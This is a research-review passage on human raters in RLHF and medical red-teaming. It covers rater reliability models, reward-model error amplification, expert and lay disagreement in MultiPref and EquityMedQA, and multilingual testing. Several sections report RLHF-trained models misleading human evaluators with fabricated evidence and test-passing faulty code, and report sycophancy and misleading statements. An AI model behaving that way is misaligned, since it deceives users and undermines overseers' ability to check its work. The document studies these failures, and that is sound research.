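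A rater whose $\beta$ is above zero, however low, still votes for the better answer more than half of the time. Carelessness has a similar effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a careless rater as someone who flips a coin. If half of the raters flip coins and the other half choose the better answer 80% of the time, the better answer gets 65% of the votes. The reward model learns too small a gap between the answers but still learns the right order, and more votes make that order clearer.

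### Raters who prefer the wrong answer

Low reliability can't explain why a group of raters would consistently choose the worse answer. For that, the raters must be judging something other than what the developer wants to measure. Suppose a rater's perceived value of an answer, $v$, is a weighted sum of its accuracy and its presentation:

$$v = w \times \text{accuracy} + (1 - w) \times \text{presentation}$$

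The weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. It may be low because the rater cares about style or cannot judge accuracy.

The two answers about the drug that becomes toxic within days can be scored on an invented scale. The blunt answer, which recommends an early blood test, gets 9 for accuracy and 4 for presentation. The polished answer, which recommends waiting two weeks, gets 4 for accuracy and 9 for presentation. If a rater gives accuracy a weight of $w$ and presentation a weight of $1-w$, the blunt answer's advantage in perceived value is $5w - 5(1-w)$, or $10w - 5$. The rater therefore tends to prefer the blunt answer only if $w$ is above 0.5.

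An expert with a $w$ of 0.85 perceives the accurate answer's value as 3.5 higher than the other answer's, while a lay rater with a $w$ of 0.38 perceives it as 1.2 lower. Both raters apply their own standards equally consistently, with a $\beta$ of 0.5. If perceived value replaces reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the expert chooses the accurate answer 85% of the time and the lay rater chooses it 35% of the time.

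If both raters' $\beta$ doubles to 1, the expert's figure rises to 97%, but the lay rater's falls to 23% because being more consistent makes the lay rater wrong more often. A developer who removes inconsistent raters, or pays for more careful reading, could therefore raise agreement while making the data worse.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives a negative $\beta$ to a rater who consistently prefers the worse option, so a reward model can learn from that rater's votes by reversing them. Reversing all of a lay rater's votes would be a mistake, however, because they tend to be wrong only when the bad advice is better presented. If the two answers about the drug were equally polished, the same lay rater with a $\beta$ of 0.5 would choose the accurate one 72% of the time.

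### How many experts a pool needs

Developers often mix experts and lay raters in one pool. Suppose that, on pairs like the one about the drug, experts choose the accurate answer 85% of the time and lay raters 35% of the time. These figures are invented. If a share $s$ of the votes comes from experts, the accurate answer's share of all votes is:

$$0.85s + 0.35(1-s) = 0.35 + 0.5s$$

When experts cast 20% of the votes, the accurate answer gets 45% of the total and the reward model learns to rank the answers in the wrong order. Experts would have to cast more than 30% of the votes to correct the ranking. If the lay raters were merely noisy and chose the accurate answer 55% of the time, it would get 61% of the votes from the same pool. The reward model would then learn the right order, though with a smaller margin than from expert votes alone.

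| | Lay raters right 35% of the time | Lay raters right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer's share of votes, 20% experts | 45% | 61% |
| Fitted reward gap in its favour | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Majority of three lay raters is right | 28% | 57% |

The last row assumes that the three lay raters vote independently. If each is right with probability $q$, the majority is right with probability $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$. As with physicians grading difficult diagnoses, a majority vote is right less often than a single rater when each rater is usually wrong.

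Collecting more votes also makes a wrong answer more likely to win when most raters favour it. If 45% of the pool favours the accurate answer, the wrong answer would lead in about 82% of 100-vote samples and in almost all 1,000-vote samples. The votes alone would not reveal the problem. Hosseini and colleagues show that reversing every reward and the sign of every rater's $\beta$ explains a set of votes equally well, so their method has to assume that reliable raters outnumber the reversed ones. In a pool with 20% experts, that assumption would lead the method to treat the lay raters as the reliable ones.

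Real lay raters could choose the more accurate answer more or less than half the time. The trust ratings that Shekar and colleagues collected suggest that lay people would choose the more accurate of two medical answers about 56% of the time. But the Elo ratings from Wu and Aji's study imply that crowdworkers would choose a short correct answer over a fluent one full of major errors only 42% of the time, compared with about 69% for the study's graduates. At those two rates, graduates would again have to cast about 30% of all votes before the correct answer got half. The graduates' rate is uncertain because they judged so few pairs. The study also had no questions that needed specialist knowledge.

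Noisy votes from non-experts may not be worth collecting once a reward model is fairly good. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further.

### How training magnifies a small error

A reward gap of −0.20 looks harmless, but training can turn it into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step. In the ideal case, the probability that the trained model gives an answer $y$ is proportional to:

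$$\pi_0(y) \, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, $r(y)$ is the answer's reward and $\lambda$ is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model means a larger $\lambda$. Suppose the starting model gives the accurate and the polished wrong answer equally often, and the reward gaps are those from the two pools with 20% experts. The trained model would then give the accurate answer this often:

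| Training strength $\lambda$ | Lay raters right 35% of the time | Lay raters right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 61% |
| 5 | 27% | 90% |
| 10 | 12% | 99% |

Random error in the votes does little damage here, because strong training also magnifies a small margin in favor of the right answer. The misled pool's vote differs from the noisy pool's by only 16 percentage points, but a model trained on the misled pool's choices is usually wrong.

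Developers can also skip this training and have the model write several answers, then show the user the one with the highest reward. If the model is equally likely to write the accurate answer or the wrong one, the reward model may still score the wrong one slightly higher. In that case, a user shown the highest-scoring of four answers will see the accurate one only when all four are accurate, which happens about 6% of the time.

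The damage is smaller if the starting model rarely makes the mistake. With a reward gap of −0.20 and a $\lambda$ of 5, a model that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time would give it about 2.7% of the time after training. Shapira and colleagues' formula leaves out the practical limits of training, so real models may not change this much.

Sycophancy occurs when a model agrees with a user's false belief. Training increases it when answers that agree tend to earn higher rewards than answers that correct the user. In one set of experiments, these reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up tested. Raters who don't know the belief is false have no reason to prefer the correction, which may also sound less friendly.

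### The 2024 experiment on misled evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The models were small open ones that are now long out of date.

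The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so they could check the text but not read all of it. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

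| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests of each program | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. In the first row, evaluators' judgments after RLHF were wrong more than half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so they were not trying less hard. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and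 often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the experiment's code, reran part of it and found serious problems with the training. The code had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it against the story. The code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

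Chandna and colleagues then trained a newer model on the reading task with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the newer model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. When they removed the story text again and trained the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it also did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, and the change of model or prompt probably explains some of it.

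Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so their reanalysis doesn't show whether the evaluators would still have been misled. They also did not rerun the programming task or the version with the task-specific reward model, which produced the rise from 42.9% to 58.5%. However, that reward model had the same flaw. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. The original paper had not mentioned it.

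The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is more informative about training with a reward that can't detect accuracy, which is close to what happens when none of the raters knows the subject. Restoring the story fixed the reading task because the story contained the correct answer. But a reward model that scores an answer about a drug may receive the full answer and still have been trained on votes from raters who ignored the dose.

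The experiment also can't show how expertise or language changes the result, because the evaluators for each task had similar skills and those for the reading task were all native speakers. Wen and colleagues list the narrow range of evaluator ability as a limitation.

No full replication with human evaluators seems to have appeared, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In one test, Marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more vague wording, empty rhetoric and technically true but misleading statements.

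### What MultiPref shows about expertise

MultiPref is one of the few public datasets in which people with different expertise judged the same AI answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the work of 227 people, with four judgements of each pair of answers, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from screened experts. The raters made an overall choice and also compared the two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

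*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters took opposite sides on about 39% of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs, not counting pairs where every rater had only a slight preference. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements, was 0.268. In a sample of the disputed pairs, the researchers linked 38% to length, 20% to format and 20% to an unclear request. Only 14% involved a factual error or similar fault, though a pair could have several causes.

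That 14% may be too low, because the researchers had to notice an error before they could record it. If a crowdworker and a specialist disagreed because of a subtle mistake, and one answer was also longer, a researcher without the specialist's knowledge could easily attribute the disagreement to length. But many of MultiPref's prompts, such as one asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, didn't need a specialist.

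Zhang and colleagues also trained standard Bradley–Terry reward models, some on majority votes and others on all the individual votes. Both kinds favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. Keeping only the majority vote discards the disagreement before training starts, so if two lay raters outvote a pharmacologist, the dataset records the same label as if all three had agreed.

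Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers. The two experts rating each comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, so about half the comparisons had no single expert verdict to compare with the crowdworkers'. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie.

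These figures depend heavily on how the analyst treats split votes. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% under different rules for breaking ties.

It is also unclear how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise. Any two pairs of raters will sometimes choose opposite winners, and Jha does not report how often this happens when each pair contains one expert and one crowdworker. A second dataset, MT-Bench, allows a rough comparison. Its creators and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. Both groups had expertise, yet they chose opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

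Despite the disagreements, the experts' and the crowdworkers' votes produced the same ranking of MultiPref's six AI models. Jha warns against relying much on this agreement, because switching rater groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, enough to change the order when models are close. Jha estimates that at least one model would change places 28% of the time in a ranking of six and 86% of the time in a ranking of ten, assuming the models are evenly spaced.

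Jha also suggests that reward models are more exposed to rater error than rankings because they learn from individual comparisons, but does not test this. A reward model also averages over many comparisons, so random reversals would partly cancel out. Reversals would do lasting harm if crowdworkers consistently favoured something experts marked down, such as confident wording, but Jha's totals don't show whether they did.

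MultiPref also has no answer key, so neither group's choices can be marked right or wrong. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each rater's reliability and finds that most are reliable and a minority are less so. But such estimates come from the votes themselves, so an expert who disagrees with the other raters could look careless. To test whether crowdworkers are misled or just make random errors, specialists would need to check the facts in a sample of technical answers and compare the results with each group's truthfulness ratings.

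Jha also had three language models judge MultiPref's comparisons. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because developers had trained the models on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha did not test this. Jha first blamed noise in the labels, but withdrew that explanation. If it were right, the more self-consistent judges would have leaned more towards the crowdworkers, but they leaned less. A developer who checked one of these LLM judges against crowdworkers would therefore report higher agreement with humans than one who checked the same judge against experts.

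## Specialists and non-specialists as red-teamers

Preference data cover only the questions that people happened to ask. Red-teamers deliberately look for questions that a model answers badly. Thinking of such a question and recognising that the answer is harmful are separate jobs. A patient taking the drug that becomes toxic within days might ask when to have a blood test, then accept the advice to wait two weeks. A pharmacologist would reject that advice, but would see it only if somebody asked the question.

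As an invented example, suppose 30% of patients' questions trigger a particular fault in the AI's answers, and patients recognise it in 10% of those answers. Only 10% of specialists' questions trigger the fault, but specialists recognise it in 80% of the answers that contain it. Working alone, patients would find the fault with 3% of their questions and specialists with 8% of theirs. If specialists judged the answers to patients' questions, they would find it in 24% of them.

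Outside medicine, computer scientists may rarely red-team models with experts from other fields. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 researchers who red-team language models. None had done this work with experts from outside computer science.

### Thinking of a revealing question

Clinicians can draw test questions from their own work. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 46 people, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, formed 12 groups, each with at least one clinician. A clinician described their usual work, and the group spent about two hours testing how four models might help with it. The groups reported 32 prompts that produced potentially harmful answers. In one, the user asked GPT-4o to answer as a joint replacement surgeon and described a 79-year-old woman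 with severe knee pain and shooting pain down the back of her leg. GPT-4o favoured a knee replacement. The researchers thought she more likely had sciatica, another nerve problem or an inflamed bursa, none of which is a good reason to replace a knee.

Specialists also know about rare, dangerous conditions that other testers might not think to ask about. But only one of the 32 prompts fell into the workshop's category for rare diseases and cases that need deep expertise. Most of the prompts were about treatment or diagnosis, so the clinicians may have helped mainly by knowing what doctors would ask. The workshop was short, though, and many specialties had no representative.

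Patients ask different questions from doctors because they often don't know which details matter. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 222 questions that search engines commonly suggest. When asked what to do if a child swallows a penny, GPT-4o never asked whether the parent was sure it was a penny, although a button battery would need emergency removal. When asked how to treat sciatica in pregnancy, it accepted the patient's diagnosis and did not mention that back pain can be a sign of early labour. A doctor would probably have ruled out early labour before asking about sciatica, so a doctor's question might not have exposed the fault.

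These questions were tidier than many real messages because the researchers used correct grammar and punctuation. They also came from search suggestions, and people may give a chatbot more context than they give a search engine.

A more controlled test suggests that a patient's way of asking can itself make errors more likely. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* tested a language model on 80 fictional cases, asking about each as a patient, as a general physician and as an orthopaedic specialist. In cases with warning signs of a serious condition, the patient version had the highest observed rate of safety-critical errors, and the model was especially likely to underestimate the urgency. Testers who ask only as doctors would therefore tend to overestimate how safe that model is for patients.

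Questions that expose a model's failures can also stop doing so. Balazadeh and colleagues repeated their prompts two to four months later and could not reproduce many of the failures, in some cases even on the original model. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), a larger exercise, also found new failures in newer models. For 81 of its 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate answer but at least one newer model did not. Testing only for old failures would miss these new ones.

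### Judging the answers

Chang and colleagues put 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals into teams, each with at least one physician and one technical participant. The clinicians suggested realistic and ethically difficult scenarios, and the technical participants contributed knowledge of how models respond to different prompts. The teams graded the answers, and six medical students then reviewed all of them.

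*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) relied more on automation. Three clinicians at John Snow Labs, a health care AI company, wrote the scenarios, but a language model did most of the initial scoring.

| Study | Source of the questions | Judges | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balazadeh and colleagues | 12 groups, each with a clinician | The groups themselves | 32 prompts, with no failure rate because groups did not record good answers |
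| Chang and colleagues | Mixed clinical and technical teams | Two medical students per answer, and a third if they disagreed | 20.1% of 1,504 answers inappropriate |
| Draelos and colleagues | Common search questions | One physician per question, who did not know which chatbot wrote which answer | 21.6–43.2% problematic and 5–13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot |
| Feier and colleagues | Three clinicians | GPT-5, with human review of about 10% of answers | Average scores of 0.79–0.98 out of 1 for 11 models |

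The failure rates aren't comparable, because the studies used different questions and definitions. Chang and colleagues' teams were trying to write difficult prompts, so their 20.1% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Draelos and colleagues used common questions, but they collected nearly all the answers in late 2024, from chatbots that newer models have since replaced.

A non-specialist could recognise some of the failures. When a user asked GPT-3.5 for the due date of a patient whose last period was on September 1, it answered November 30. Other failures were easy to miss. A user asked GPT-4 whether a woman with chest pain could be having a certain kind of heart attack even though her heart tracing did not show the typical sign. It said no, but a reviewer pointed out that the sign may appear only on a later tracing. In another answer, GPT-4 cited three real papers,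 none of which supported its advice. Anyone can check that a paper exists, but a reviewer has to read and understand it to find that it is irrelevant.

The 15 physicians in Draelos and colleagues' study rarely complained about the writing. The most common problem was that the chatbot had not asked about the patient's history when the answer depended on it. A lay rater would have little reason to object to such an answer. Only one physician judged each answer, so the study can't show how often another physician would have disagreed. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable because the same physician rated all four answers to a question.

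As a grader, GPT-5 had a weakness similar to that of lay raters. Feier and colleagues' reviewers found that it tended to give too much credit to answers whose empathetic wording hid missing safety advice, including answers about suicidal thoughts and chest pain. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, which is a reason to treat the ranking cautiously. Even Claude Opus 4.1, which averaged 0.973, scored zero on at least one scenario.

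### EquityMedQA: three groups of raters

Few studies have different kinds of people judge the same red-teaming answers. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) did so for bias in medical answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2. The study covered six kinds of bias, including stereotypes, information that was inaccurate for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced assumption in the question.

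Their collection, EquityMedQA, contains seven sets of adversarial questions, designed to provoke bad answers. People wrote some and a language model wrote others.

| Question set | Number rated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Openly adversarial queries | 182 | Written by people, often with biased assumptions, typing errors or unclear intent |
| US health disparities | 300 | Written by people to sound well-intentioned |
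| Earlier failures, manual | 150 | Written by people who had studied Med-PaLM 2's faults |
| Earlier failures, automated | 661 | Med-PaLM 2's variations on questions it had answered badly |
| Tropical diseases | 106 | Based on invented patients with 52 diseases |
| Changed details, manual | 123 pairs | Written by people, with a change such as the patient's race or location |
| Changed details, automated | 200 pairs | Written by Med-PaLM 2 in the same way |

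The tropical disease set shows one way to cover rare cases without a specialist in each. The researchers worked from health authorities' lists and arrived at questions such as how to treat a young woman with Guinea worm who collects water from a stream. Automated questions were easy to produce, but raters generally reported less bias in answers to them than in answers to questions written by people.

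The study collected 17,099 ratings. Physicians and health-equity experts rated every set. US consumers without professional training in either field rated only a mixed set of 140 questions from ordinary medical collections and 100 of the openly adversarial queries.

| | Physicians | Equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 11 | 9 | 262 |
| Rate of reported bias, mixed set | 0.078 | 0.220 | 0.43 |
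| Rate of reported bias, adversarial sets | 0.141 | 0.126 | – |
| Krippendorff's alpha, mixed set | 0.090 | 0.121 | 0.024 |

On the mixed set, equity experts reported bias nearly three times as often as physicians, and consumers reported it about twice as often as equity experts. But the two expert groups reported similar rates across the adversarial sets, and physicians reported more bias than equity experts in answers to ordinary health searches, so a fixed difference in strictness can't explain the pattern.

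### Sensitivity or false alarms

A group may report more bias because it notices more or because it raises more false alarms. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is truly biased, the rate at which a group flags answers is:

$$\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

EquityMedQA has no answer key, so nobody knows $\pi$. Two invented scenarios both reproduce the rates on the mixed set, about 22% for equity experts and 8% for physicians:

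| | If 25% of answers are biased | If 5% of answers are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Equity experts | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 97% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 81% |
| Physicians | Sensitivity 22%, specificity 97% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 96% |

If a quarter of the answers are biased, the physicians miss most of the bias. If only 5% are biased, about four-fifths of the equity experts' flags are false alarms.

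Another part of the study gives some evidence that the equity experts were responding to real differences between answers. Raters compared answers from Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor, Med-PaLM, and said which was more biased or called a tie. For ordinary health questions, physicians called a tie in 96% of comparisons, while equity experts judged the newer model's answer less biased in 19.3% and the older model's in 2.0%. If the experts' judgments had been random false alarms, they would have fallen about equally on both models. The experts may have been reacting to how complete the answers were rather than to bias, since their preferences often concerned whether an answer included different groups' experiences.

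The consumers' ratings are harder to interpret. Consumers barely agreed on which answers were biased, with an alpha close to zero. Participants aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings and those aged 65 or over in 22%. The researchers had assigned the answers at random, so differences between the answers are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The age groups may have had different ideas of what counts as bias. Black participants also reported more bias than White participants, perhaps because some had personal experience that helped them recognise it. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may have brought a wider range of perspectives, but may also have reported bias as a precaution when they lacked the knowledge to judge.

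Nine further questions provide a partial check because they test for known racial misconceptions in medicine. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and White patients, and only one physician and one equity expert flagged it. Most raters also passed answers that recommended outdated kidney function formulas that adjust for race. Both groups missed real faults, perhaps because they were tired or working too fast, since their median time across all the rating tasks was just over a minute per item.

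### When one vote should count

Under a majority rule, the answer about skin thickness would pass, because even with the two groups combined, only two of the ten raters flagged it. An any-vote rule, which flags an answer if at least one rater objects, would catch it.

Majority voting suits preference data when most raters tend to judge correctly, because a lone dissenting vote is then usually random error. In red-teaming, however, a single rater may be the only one who knows the relevant fact, and the claim about skin is false regardless of how many raters notice.

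Under the any-vote rule, every rater's false alarms also count. Suppose five raters independently check 1,000 answers, 20 of which contain a fault. Each rater has a 20% chance of noticing each fault and wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers.

| Rule | Faulty answers caught, out of 20 | Sound answers flagged, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five raters | 13 | 222 |
| At least three of five raters | 1 | 1 |

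Under the any-vote rule, a specialist has 235 answers to check instead of 1,000, and those answers contain 13 of the 20 faults. The majority rule misses nearly all the faults. A developer can therefore use a single flag as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of a fault.

Selecting every answer that at least one rater flags would hardly narrow the search if the raters flag as often as EquityMedQA's consumers. If three people each independently flagged 43% of answers, 81% would receive at least one flag.

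The voting rule also changes the reported failure rate. On the mixed set, majority voting lowered the rate of bias to 1.7% for physicians, 8.0% for equity experts and 21% for consumers. Pfohl and colleagues found that the any-vote rule widened the differences between rater groups, while majority voting narrowed them. Readers therefore need to know the voting rule to interpret a published rate of bias.

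The researchers had themselves treated a single physician's flag as enough reason to study an answer. They examined the 121 Med-PaLM 2 answers that at least one of three physicians had flagged in an earlier round, and wrote new questions to test the same weaknesses. They noticed that the model often failed to challenge biased assumptions, and added this fault to the rating form. If they had required a majority of the physicians to flag an answer, they would have had fewer answers to learn from.

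### Red-teaming in several languages

Language affects both the questions red-teamers ask and how well they judge the answers. Someone who lives in Singapore may ask about Panadol, a brand of paracetamol, while an American tester would think of Tylenol. Translating the American's question word for word would not produce the question a Singaporean patient would ask. A tester also has to understand the answer well enough to notice when a polite sentence contains dangerous advice.

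Most multilingual exercises have covered subjects other than medicine. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government bodies tested two models in ten languages for harms such as privacy violations and help with crime. Native speakers checked the translated prompts. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. The report concludes that literal translation is not enough and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture.

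Some answers were also hard to judge. In languages including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions, so a rater who read only the opening could wrongly pass the answer. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, models tended to refuse indirectly, and a rater unfamiliar with that convention might mistake the refusal for agreement. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

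Native speakers can also recognise harms that outsiders would miss. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), native speakers of eight languages wrote red-teaming prompts and marked each harm as "global" or "local". Local harms require knowledge of a culture or its history to understand fully. *Going PLACES* (2026) tested image generators with participants in the Global South. Its regional datasets each include prompts in 25 to 55 languages, compared with 21 in an earlier collection.

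It is less clear whether specialists make better multilingual testers. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a test for cultural bias run by Singapore's digital development authority. In a half-day challenge, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In a later online round, 308 participants flagged 3,104 answers, and annotators accepted 1,887. The acceptance rate was about 60% in both rounds, so the experts' flags were no more likely to be accepted than the online participants'. The experts found far more failures per person, but the rounds differed in format, countries and time available, so expertise may not be the reason.

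Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the experts' accepted findings. Weaker safeguards could explain this, but IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills also played a part. People may be better at coming up with revealing questions in the language they use every day.

An LLM judge can help review large numbers of answers, but its judgments need checking in each language. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators reviewed 3,000 answers in South Asian languages, and their agreement with GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.64. The annotators' guidelines mirrored the instructions GPT-4o received, which may have raised the agreement.

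Most medical red-teaming has been done in one language at a time. Chang and colleagues' prompts were all in English. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes about 10,000 adversarial medical questions in Chinese, which the developers used to train a model to answer more cautiously. In the same project, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed the tasks, and nearly half of these physicians were in their first two years of residency. Neither project compared native with non-native speakers as testers, so the results can't show whether a physician working in a second language would ask less revealing questions or miss more of the harmful answers.

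## Ways to choose, support and weight raters

Developers have to hire raters now, although nobody has yet compared how physicians who are native speakers and those who are not rate the same answers. They can make the task easier to judge, test raters before hiring them, give some votes more weight, or assign part of the work to a language model. Each remedy reduces some errors but not others, and a few can make errors that raters share harder to detect.

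### Splitting up the task

A single vote for the better answer combines judgments of clarity and correctness, but developers can collect these separately. For medical advice, patients can report whether they understood it and could follow it, while physicians check whether it is medically correct. Physicians should also report errors separately from their preference, because otherwise an answer with a dangerous dose can win whenever the other answer is worse.

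Adding missing details to test questions should reduce disagreement too, since physicians grading HealthBench disagreed about twice as often when a prompt lacked context. But if every question is complete, developers can't test whether the model asks for details a real patient left out, so it makes sense to keep some questions incomplete and tell graders what the model should have asked.

Developers can also choose how much text a rater judges at once. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app, each with one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers, with three rating each one. They rated it once as a whole and once sentence by sentence, using up to six randomly chosen sentences.

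| Criterion | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| The answer is relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| The answer communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentences. Rating single sentences seems to improve agreement on correctness, probably because a physician can check one claim against what they know. But it lowers agreement on relevance, which depends on how the sentences fit together.

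The figures for correctness may be flattering. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that people guessing at random would use every category equally often. Suppose two physicians each pass 95% of sentences at random and fail the rest. They agree on 90.5% of sentences, and with three categories Randolph's kappa is:

$$\frac{0.905 - 1/3}{1 - 1/3} \approx 0.86$$

The physicians did pass nearly every sentence, so the high agreement does not show that they would have agreed on which sentences were wrong.

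The physicians' own answers also scored higher on correctness when raters judged individual sentences, averaging 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.78 when raters judged whole answers. The physicians wrote less than the models did, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for correctness. Raters may instead have marked the short answers down for omissions, which they can't see in a single sentence.

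Rating a whole answer took 239 seconds, and rating its sentences took 460. At the physicians' pay of $25 an hour, that is $1.66 and $3.19 per answer. Rating only three sentences would cost about as much as rating the whole answer, and scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from six. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the three sentences were among the six. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate a model's average quality but a poor way to find a dangerous statement. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer gives a wrong dose, a random sample of three will include it only 37.5% of the time.

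Neither method worked well for risks, because a missing warning does not appear in any sentence. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying risk checklists, which would tell raters what to look for, as checklists do in clinical examinations.

### Testing raters before and during the work

A qualification is only indirect evidence that someone can find errors in an AI answer. Bologna and colleagues hired their physicians through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and acknowledge that some credentials could have been outdated, overstated or false, so they also ran two pilot studies in which candidates had to explain any large disagreement with the others.

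A more direct test is to hide items with known answers among the ordinary work. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe this as the default on many crowdsourcing platforms, though such items are costly and not always available. The choice of items determines what the test measures. In one dataset used in the paper, workers judged which of two people in photographs was older, and the dataset's creators removed workers who did badly on pairs with a large age gap. Easy items like these catch people who click at random, but they can't show whether a careful person can judge a close case.

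A useful set of hidden items for checking medical raters needs obvious errors, errors that only someone with the relevant knowledge would notice, and sound answers. A rater who approves an answer recommending bleach for a sore throat is careless, but a careful rater without that knowledge could still approve waiting two weeks to test a patient on a drug that becomes toxic within days.

Even a short test can separate raters whose skill differs widely. Suppose each rater checks outputs containing ten planted errors and must find at least six to pass. A rater who normally finds 80% of errors will pass 97% of the time, and one who finds 30% will pass 5% of the time. But a rater who finds 70% will pass 85% of the time, so ten items are too few to rank good raters.

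Some teams screen raters by agreement instead. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) had six medical experts mark AI answers to open-ended examination questions, with 15 control items in each expert's set. The researchers discarded one expert's 184 valid annotations because that expert's marks on the controls stood out from the others'. The remaining experts agreed almost perfectly on the controls (kappa = 0.921). They could see the official answers, so the outlier was probably wrong. On harder questions without official answers, the same rule could remove the only specialist who had noticed a problem.

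Subject knowledge and reading ability need separate tests. For a task in English, a developer could test a Polish cardiologist's medical knowledge in Polish and their reading in English, with sentences such as "Do not stop the tablets unless your doctor tells you to". If the cardiologist passes the first test and fails the second, more time or a translation might help. A single medical test in English would not show whether the cardiologist needed help with the medicine or the language.

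A short reading test is a better way to screen raters than hiring only native speakers, because it directly measures reading ability, which varies widely among both native and non-native speakers. In the labelling experiment, even language learners did nearly as well as native speakers once their votes were combined. Hiring only native speakers would also exclude most of the world's doctors from rating answers in English. The case for native speakers is stronger when raters must judge whether an answer sounds natural or fits local customs, which a reading test doesn't cover.

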